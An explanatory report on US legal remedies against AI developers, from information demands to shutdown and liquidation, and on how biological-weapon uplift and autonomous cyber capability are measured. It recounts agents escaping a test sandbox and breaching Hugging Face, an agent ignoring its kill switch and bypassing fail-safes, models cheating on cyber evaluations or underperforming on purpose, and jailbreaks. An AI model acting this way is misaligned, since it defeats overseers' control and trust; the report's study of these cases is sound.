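# Legal remedies against AI developers for catastrophic misuse capabilities: emergency orders, injunctions, shutdown and liquidation

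## What the remedies are and what each requires

Legal remedies against an AI developer are measures by which a public authority, a court or a private plaintiff can compel the company to disclose, restrict, suspend or destroy a model, or can remove the company from its owners' control. The gravest case is a model that appears able to give a person serious help with a biological weapon, or to carry out cyberattacks without a human directing each step. Most of the relevant law is older than the technology. Anyone who wants to stop a model in the United States has to fit the facts to export control, consumer protection, the courts' power to issue injunctions or state company law, all of which developed for other purposes.

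### How developers build, host and copy a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To train one, a developer starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers and runs text, computer code and other data through them on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The numbers are changed little by little so that the model predicts the data better. Further training shapes how the model answers requests, including which ones it refuses. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored as a large but ordinary computer file. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with training the model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

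A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and users reach the model over the internet. The developer can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model from everyone, so an order addressed to the developer alone can achieve a good deal. However, the weights may also sit in cloud providers' data centres, and a complete stop may need those providers' cooperation.

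An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. A court can order the developer to take down the download page, but it cannot recover the copies that thousands of people, many of them abroad, already have. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado) concludes that a shutdown power works fully only on hosted models, and that for open-weight models intervention should come before publication. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, describes the same difficulty in older disputes over digital files, where ordering one party to delete a file left other people's copies intact. Courts would face the same problem with a hosted model if its weights were stolen or leaked.

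Maldonado also concludes that before the government restricts a hosted American model, it should show that open-weight or foreign models do not already offer the same capability. Otherwise, users will move to a model that no US authority can patch or switch off. This argument holds to the extent that the models are equally capable, which is a factual question. A model that finds a software flaw once in fifty attempts is not much of a substitute for one that finds it every time.

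### Capability, safeguards and control

A remedy may target what a model can help people do, the failure of the safeguards meant to prevent that help, or the model's own conduct. Officials and journalists often treat these as the same, but each requires different proof.

A misuse capability is a model's ability to help a person do grave harm. In June 2026 the developer Anthropic released one model in two forms. Perez recounts that the company removed some of the safeguards for Claude Mythos 5 and limited access to a few organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, or filters, that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Both forms had the same underlying capability. To prove that capability, an investigator needs a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can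 do or help with a specified harm. The evaluation does not depend on how well the public version's filters work, and it should preferably measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other means available.

Safeguard failure is a separate ground, and it was the Commerce Department's stated reason for its export order against both models that same month. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards. The evidence for this ground is a bypass that other testers can reproduce, and a record of what help it releases and how reliably. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capability. Access returned after the company trained a classifier to block the method. The model was as capable as before, so restoring access makes sense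 only if the safeguards were the ground for acting.

Loss of control means that a model acts outside or against the instructions of its developer or operator. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' cyber capabilities internally, with reduced safeguards. Some 1,200 agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them then compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Nobody had jailbroken the models and no malicious user was involved, so cutting off customers would not have prevented the intrusion. Proving such a case requires the agents' instructions, the logs of their actions and the design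 of the test environment, nearly all of which the developer holds.

The grounds can overlap. Agents that break into a company unasked can presumably do so when asked, so the July logs are also some evidence of a misuse capability. For an open-weight model, safeguards matter little and the main question is what the model can do, because anyone who holds the weights can leave off the filters and, with modest further training, remove the refusals.

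### The ladder of remedies

The table runs from the mildest remedy to the most severe. Its last column gives the usual position in US law.

| Remedy | What happens to the developer | Who can normally seek it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | It must hand over test results, logs or incident reports | An agency or state attorney general with investigative powers; a congressional committee; a party to a lawsuit |
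| Restriction of one capability or user group | It must block a kind of request or shut out a class of users, while the model keeps running | An agency whose statute covers the activity, such as the Commerce Department for exports; a government or private plaintiff in court |
| Suspension of a model | It must withdraw the model from all users, but keeps the weights | An agency whose statute reaches the model's release; a government or private plaintiff in court |
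| Halt to training | It must stop work on an unfinished model | A government or private plaintiff in court; no federal statute names this remedy |
| Deletion of a model | It must destroy the weights and every copy it holds | The Federal Trade Commission, where the developer built the model on unlawfully obtained data; a copyright or trade-secret plaintiff who has won |
| Receivership | It loses control of its business or property to a receiver, whom a court or a statute appoints | Creditors, shareholders or a government plaintiff, by applying to a court |
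| Dissolution or liquidation | The company ceases to exist, or a trustee sells its property to pay its debts | Shareholders; a state attorney general, for grave abuse of the corporate charter; creditors, through bankruptcy |

A regulator could take several steps short of a "kill switch". Maldonado proposes that it first disclose the jailbreak to the company in confidence and set a deadline for fixing it. If that fails, the regulator could require extra safeguards around the one dangerous behaviour, or limit the most capable models to approved users. The June dispute ended with Mythos 5 available again to roughly 100 vetted US institutions, which supports the feasibility of limiting access. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the United States uses blunt remedies because it has no standard process for choosing a proportionate one.

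An order can restrict one use of a model without stopping the others only if the developer can separate them. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone worldwide. Anyone drafting a narrow order should first find out whether the company is technically able to comply without a wider shutdown.

A halt to training raises a different problem of proof. The dangerous model does not exist yet, so the applicant has to argue from earlier models, partial tests or the developer's own forecasts. Congress could remove that burden through legislation. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a bill, still in committee, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would temporarily halt development of certain advanced models and let a new federal department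 order dangerous systems disconnected, modified or made inoperative. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets.

Deletion is the first irreversible step. The Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order against Everalbum, a photo-storage company, required the firm to delete models it had developed from its users' photographs. The wrong in that case was how the company got its data, so the order does not support a plaintiff who wants a lawfully built model deleted because it is dangerous. Receivership and dissolution apply to the company and leave the model's weights in existence, as property that someone will own afterwards.

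### Orders, injunctions and proof

An agency issues an administrative order under a statute, and a judge issues a court order in a lawsuit. If an agency can act directly, the developer must obey its order while asking a judge to set it aside. An emergency order goes further and takes effect before the developer has had a full hearing. If the agency can't issue orders itself, it has to sue, and the developer may carry on until a judge orders otherwise.

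Current proposals in Washington differ on whether an agency could act alone or would need a judge's decision. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown itself, according to the summary in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, a draft that Anthropic is promoting would require the Commerce Department to present its evidence to a federal judge in the District of Columbia, who would decide.

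Lawsuits are slow, so judges can act in stages. A temporary restraining order covers the first days. A federal judge may grant one without hearing the other side if the applicant shows immediate and irreparable injury, but an order granted this way normally expires within fourteen days unless the judge extends it. A temporary injunction, which many courts call a preliminary injunction, follows a hearing and lasts while the case is pending. A permanent injunction is part of the final judgment, though a court can modify or lift it later.

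The leading authority on temporary injunctions is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision. The applicant must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that an order serves the public interest. Perez notes that the Court held a mere "possibility" of irreparable harm to be too lenient a standard. The stricter standard is hard to meet for catastrophic risks, where the harm may be immense but its probability in any given month quite low.

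Damages are money a defendant pays for harm already done. The prospect of paying them may make a developer more careful, but they are a poor remedy for a released pathogen because the losses could exceed everything the company owns.

The burden of proof determines which side must convince the judge, and how firmly. In an ordinary civil case the plaintiff must show that its account is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A developer that challenges an administrative order must generally show that the agency exceeded its statutory authority, reasoned arbitrarily or skipped a required procedure. The judge usually looks only at the record the agency had when it made its decision, so an agency that acted on an undocumented briefing will have trouble defending the order.

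### Four questions

Anyone who wants to use these remedies has to determine, in order, what the model can do, whether that is enough to act on, who has the power to act, and whether anyone can carry out the order. Perez divides the subject in a similar way but adds the question of whose knowledge counts. In the June dispute, the government and the developer disagreed about who should have the final say on the model's safety, and Perez considers that disagreement central to the dispute.

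At the start of December 2026, no US statute in force gives a federal agency a general power to halt an AI model. Perez, writing in October, found no AI-specific American legal instrument that confers power to halt a running system. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on frontier models set up voluntary testing, and its section 3(c) rules out reading that scheme as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. As a commentary in Just Security points out, he could not have imposed such a requirement without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

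Congress has not provided one since. Broadband Breakfast reported that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that one of the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill on oversight of frontier developers, was still revising it.

The word "general" matters in that statement because the Commerce Department did bring about a shutdown in June. It used export-control law in a way that Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented and that Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged legally plausible on murky facts. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reads the testing scheme as apparently leaving developers free to release a model over the government's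 objections, at the risk of legal and financial backlash. The Center for American Progress, a think tank aligned with the Democrats, sees the scheme as de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress. Both descriptions can be true, since a company may have the legal right to refuse and still judge that refusing is too dangerous.

Legal power to stop a system also does not guarantee that the stop will work. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In about eighty percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the obstacle for deepfakes, fraud and similar harms was mostly that no one had clear legal or institutional authority to intervene. For physical harms and autonomous agents, it was mostly a lack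 of technical means. These are machine-coded judgements about incidents far smaller than a catastrophe, so the percentages will not carry over, but a similar split is plausible. Tom's Hardware reports that an OpenAI agent did not respond to its kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before staff shut it down by hand.

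## Measuring help with biological weapons

An agency or plaintiff that wants to restrict a model because of biological weapons has to show uplift, meaning that the model makes people more able to build such weapons. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless or simplified tasks to test the skills a weapon-maker would need, then infer from the results how dangerous the model is. Testing the model alone costs less than comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

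### Question sets, troubleshooting and planning

The cheapest way to test a model is to give it an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, covers how to fix practical problems in virology experiments and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers similar skills for pathogens that biosecurity experts picked because they could be used as weapons. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the virology test, and the latest models scored 55% to 61%.

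*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's format, in which each question lists four to ten statements and the answer has to identify all the true ones. An expert who misses one statement scores nothing on that question, so 22% doesn't mean that experts are ignorant of most of their field. Versions of the test also differ. The scores in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cover only the questions without images, which leaves out 172 of 279, while Hindustan Times counts 322 questions in all. Anyone comparing two models' scores in court should first check that both models answered the same questions.

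Other tests require open-ended work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On its biology troubleshooting questions, human experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that. In its planning tasks, a model writes full instructions for a laboratory procedure and other AI models grade them out of ten. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing. The institute checked a selection of the instructions in a laboratory, which gives the grades some support.

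One advantage of these tests in court is that an opposing expert can rerun them and compare the results with those of rival models. A low score is good evidence that a model can't give expert help, but a high score establishes only that the model can produce the knowledge. It doesn't establish that an untrained person could get that knowledge from the model, notice the mistakes in it or carry out the work by hand. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that companies used to cite below-expert scores to help rule out a risk. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer make that argument.

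### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists pose as malicious users and try to get dangerous help. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises what several of them told the New York Times in April. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that a chatbot gave him steps he had not asked about. The chatbot's developer added safeguards after his test, but he thought them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

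A transcript can prove that a product on sale gave a particular answer on a particular day. That may be enough when the ground for acting is a failure of safeguards. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because there is no comparison group and the tester is an expert. Unlike a novice, Relman knows which questions to ask and which answers are right. An agency that relies on red-teaming should keep every transcript, including the failed attempts, and have a second specialist check whether the answers are accurate and whether the same material was already easy to find.

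Red-teaming can also produce evidence in the developer's favour. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, lists weaknesses in the model, including over-complicated designs and poor judgement about which plans were feasible.

### Trials on paper

An uplift trial gives some participants the model and others only the internet, then compares their results. If assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is good evidence that the model caused it. Such trials are recent, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running one. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

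The UK AI Security Institute later found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and people easily mistake a ratio of odds for a ratio of chances. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-only biology tasks and reported, as their headline result, that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is also an odds ratio. Accuracy was just over 17% with models and about 5% without, so those with models were about three and a half times as accurate.

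The effect is still large. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. Experts, working without models and with 15 to 30 minutes per question, scored 22.2%. The models made no clear difference in one set of tasks where everyone received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because participants who had the paper didn't need to search the literature. If so, part of the uplift in other tasks came from models helping people find and digest published work.

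The nearest thing to a trial with 2026 models was also done on paper. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, the safety report it published for Claude Mythos Preview, includes two uplift trials with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. *CB Threat Models* reports that in one trial, which used a catastrophic scenario, nobody produced a plan that the graders considered both highly uplifted and credibly executable. In the other, participants wrote virology protocols. Mythos Preview helped them more than the older Opus 4.6 did, but the protocols still contained several critical failures. *Section 2*, another summary of the card, gives an average of 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6.

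### The laboratory trial

Only one large published trial has had novices do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without technical help from staff on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence of steps. The developers' safety classifiers were off, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

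| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence completed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell-culture task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Cell-culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated later from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

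Access to models made no significant difference to the main outcome, though two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead. But for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without, and the model group finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI models, with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The intervals for the pooled estimate and the core sequence both happen to end at 2.62, but they describe different quantities.

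A developer's lawyer may cite this trial as proof that chatbots do not help novices make viruses. The trial was too small to prove that. Suppose that models really doubled the completion rate, from 6% to 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the effect. In their main test, Hong and colleagues looked only for an improvement, which lowers the requirement to about 280 people per group. They had roughly 76 per group.

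The groups would have been large enough at the completion rates they had planned for, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the observed rates were much lower. At those lower rates, they estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. From a completion rate of 6.6%, those would be rises to about 12% and 17%.

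The result does count against a very large effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute project, surveyed 30 practised forecasters and 47 biosecurity and virology experts on the outcome. According to Hong and colleagues, they predicted that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them. Both figures were too high. The roughly threefold gain that Zhang and colleagues measured on written tasks also lies outside the interval for the core sequence, though the tasks were different.

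Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models by the start of December 2026. The reasons include both cost and time. A co-author of the Hong trial, writing for METR, estimates that it cost $1.9 million. Four people worked on it for over a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that developers run on each new model. As he acknowledges, this assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it doesn't work for open-weight models. Because trials would be so infrequent, an agency asking for an emergency order will almost always have to rely on cheaper tests of the model in question.

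A new AI Biosecurity Lab in the United Kingdom may help fill the gap. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the country set up the lab this autumn with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab's findings favoured either company, an opposing litigant would certainly ask about that funding.

### Biological design models

Chatbots are trained mainly on text, while specialised biological design models learn from protein or genetic sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes how these design models predict the effects of mutations and generate new proteins, genes or longer stretches of a genome. They mostly help people who already have training and a laboratory, by letting them explore designs they would not have found themselves.

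That is changing as chatbots become able to operate the design tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can do some design work on their own, which opens the tools to less skilled users and lets experts try far more designs. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests chatbots and design tools in combination. An investigator who examines a chatbot without tools, or a design model without a chatbot, may therefore underestimate what a user could do with both.

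*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) measures design ability without making anything dangerous by using experiments that laboratories have already done. The model gets a harmful design task from one of eight risk categories, and evaluators compare its proposed mutations with existing measurements of how such variants behave. They run the tasks with and without specialised tools to see how much the tools help. The method is cheap and safe, but it can only score variants that somebody has measured. If the measurements are public, the model may have seen them in training, in which case a good score would partly reflect memory.

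General-purpose models are also tested on design. According to the *Section 2* summary, Mythos Preview's average score on a task linking genetic sequences to their functions was above the 75th percentile of leading American specialists, but the model did not consistently match the 90th.

A designed sequence is still a computer file. Someone has to obtain the DNA, assemble it, get it to work in living cells and show that the result behaves as predicted, and any of these steps can fail. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that putting genetic material into cells does not reliably produce a virus. An evaluator's report should therefore separate designs that score highly on a computer from designs that somebody has built and tested.

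*BioFirewall* (2026) recounts that in 2025 researchers used openly available protein-design models to create variants of proteins of concern that evaded the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The researchers then worked with four suppliers to improve detection. The evasion was evidence of a gap in the screening, though not that the variants would do harm. An agency could have responded by requiring the improved detection.

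In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported 16 AI-designed genomes that became working viruses, which infect and kill bacteria. The result shows that a model can design a complete working virus, at least a simple one, when an expert laboratory uses it. It does not show whether anyone could do the same with a virus that infects people. The training data for Evo 2, one of the models used, excluded viruses known to infect humans. But anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the missing data, so the exclusion is a weaker protection once the weights are public.

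Many of these tools are already public. The review cites an assessment of 57 leading tools, which found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component and that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. An order against the developer would come too late for the fully open ones.

### Choices that change the result

The same model can look harmless or alarming depending on how evaluators set up the test, and especially on who uses the model. Hong and colleagues gave their novices four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Trained biologists would ask better questions and catch more errors, but the laboratory evidence so far covers only novices, who are the least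 likely to succeed. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams, though these teams are harder to recruit and score.

Testers should turn the safeguards off to measure what the model can do, and leave them on to measure what the public can get from it. Claude Fable 5's filters divert some biology questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, so a tester who forgot the filters were on would often be grading Opus 4.8 instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complains about how broad a range of biology questions the filters divert.

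Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on, and 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign in their written responses of difficulty getting past them. The paper describes these participants as having had little difficulty, but many of the questions may not have triggered a safeguard at all. The UK AI Security Institute tested safeguards more directly by timing its attackers, who took ten minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. In every system it has tested, the institute has found a jailbreak that works across many kinds of harmful request.

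Evaluators also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's ability. Better prompts, software tools and repeated attempts raise scores, and the UK institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. It has found that some models can deliberately underperform when told to. A developer that cites a low score in its defence should therefore have to show how hard its testers tried to get a higher one.

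In a legal dispute over a model, the useful comparison is between people who have that model and people who have the best alternative that would remain available, since a malicious user could switch to another model. Nearly all these trials instead compare a model with the internet alone, which measures the value of having AI at all. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 came close to the useful comparison, although both were its own models.

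Evaluators often withhold details for security. The UK institute publishes scores but not its high-risk tasks, and it doesn't name the models in its charts. This is sensible because published questions can help a malicious reader and leak into the next model's training data. But it also means the developer can't check the scores presented to a judge. An agency should plan from the start to let the judge and a few vetted experts for the developer see the tasks and answers under seal.

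### Test scores or laboratory evidence

Researchers disagree about what to assume while laboratory evidence is so thin. Zhang and colleagues would act on the test scores, and conclude that governments and developers must either show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or put much stronger guardrails in place. SecureBio's Jasper Götting made a related argument in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, saying that getting an assembled answer to a typed question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them.

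Abi Olvera, who is more sceptical, points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a weapon requires many steps in a row to succeed. With seven steps and a 50% chance at each, the attempt succeeds less than 1% of the time, so help with a few steps still leaves success very unlikely. But if a model raised the chance at three of the steps to 70%, the total would rise from 0.8% to about 2%, and if it did so at all seven, to about 8%. The danger then depends on how many people try, which no test of a model can measure.

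Researchers disagree about why the novices in the Hong trial failed, which limits what the trial can settle. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they lacked manual skill and needed to watch someone do the work. But in a SecureBio and RAND analysis listed by Homeland Security News Wire, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. Newer models may well have partly corrected this, and to that extent the 2025 result is out of date, but a lack of manual skill would persist however good the advice became.

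According to the Greek news site Enikos, Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk and worries more about models trained on genomes. Anthropic thinks its model Mythos 5 can help with known weapons. It also thinks the model does not cross its threshold for novel ones, but calls this a "much less clear judgment" than before. It thinks that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

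METR advises developers to build safeguards before a study shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop. A company can adopt that policy on suspicion alone, but an applicant in court has to prove its case. It could use the published evidence to prove that current models give expert-level written help, but the court would still have to infer that a novice could use that help to make a working pathogen.

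## Measuring autonomous cyber capability

Cyber capability is easier to measure than help with biological weapons, because evaluators can build their own computer network and let a model attack it. Autonomy, meaning how many steps in a row a model completes without human help, matters most for an emergency order. If a model can do only some of the steps, a skilled person still has to do the rest, but a model that can do all of them lets an unskilled person attack a company and a skilled one attack many companies at once.

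### Exercises and software flaws

In the simplest tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model must find a weakness in a small target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its exercises by difficulty. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

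Each exercise tests one skill in isolation, so a high score is weak evidence of autonomy. Published scores also vary for the same model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives Mythos Preview 68.6% on AISI's expert tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%. The Mythos Preview figure is lower than another published score for that model, probably because the tasks differed. A gap of about three points between two models is too small to support a legal distinction between them. In July 2026, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agency should therefore have someone read the record of each successful run to check that the model did what the exercise was meant to test.

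Searching for flaws in real software is a harder test, because nobody has planted an answer. The most valuable find is a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any Elite challenges. Both did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the ratings are at best a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

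OpenAI ran its own searches and reported that Astra had found flaws in a browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. This was part of the company's evidence for placing the model at its Critical level for cyber risk. Such evidence has an advantage in court because the software's maker can confirm whether a flaw exists. However, it covers only part of an attack, because an intruder who has broken into one computer usually still has to find and reach the valuable data.

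### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to complete a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network, and the attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

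The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had failed that range.

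Ten attempts leave a lot of room for chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is the rate p at which a model would succeed three or more times only 2.5% of the time:

P(3 or more successes in 10) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.07

The upper limit is about 0.65, the rate at which three or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The same calculation gives the other intervals below. The last two rows are for Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI reported on in December.

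| Model | Range | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
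| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

An agency can conclude from 3 successes in 10 attempts that the model can complete the attack, because one genuine success proves that, but not that the model does so reliably. The range results alone also don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better at The Last Ones. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes, in either direction, about 26% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower strengthens the case for an improvement.

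Results that favour a developer also need to be read with caution. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 31%, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Even at a true rate of 7%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about half the time. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the victim and make the next one harder, but the attacker can move on to another company.

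These intervals cover only random variation between runs, not the possibility that the range differs from real networks. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't address that possibility. Estimating a rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 attempts, which would cost about $16,000 in computing at the price of the cheapest Zero Energy runs, a small fraction of the $1.9 million spent on the laboratory trial with novices. An agency that seeks a severe remedy based on ten runs should expect a judge to ask why it didn't do more.

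### How quickly the tasks get longer

AISI also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long human experts take. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow to 2.8 times its length at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second.

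Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI did not know whether these results marked a faster trend or a single jump, partly because its tests were no longer hard enough. Only six tasks take human experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

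A developer's lawyer might overstate some of the uncertainty. Leaving out any one model still gives a pre-Mythos doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on general software tasks imply a similar 4.2 months. The tests limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, while the range tests allowed up to 100 million. The lower limit makes models comparable over time but understates what the newest can do.

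A trend is poor evidence about any one model, so an agency that can test the model should do so. A trend is more useful to an applicant who wants training halted and has no finished model to test. It also gives a judge a reason to distrust old tests. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an evaluation from the previous winter covered models with less than a third of the current horizon.

### Zero Energy

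The Last Ones contains weaknesses that its designers planted. AISI built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no planted route to compromise, with help from a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models had taken over the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

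Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time it was used.

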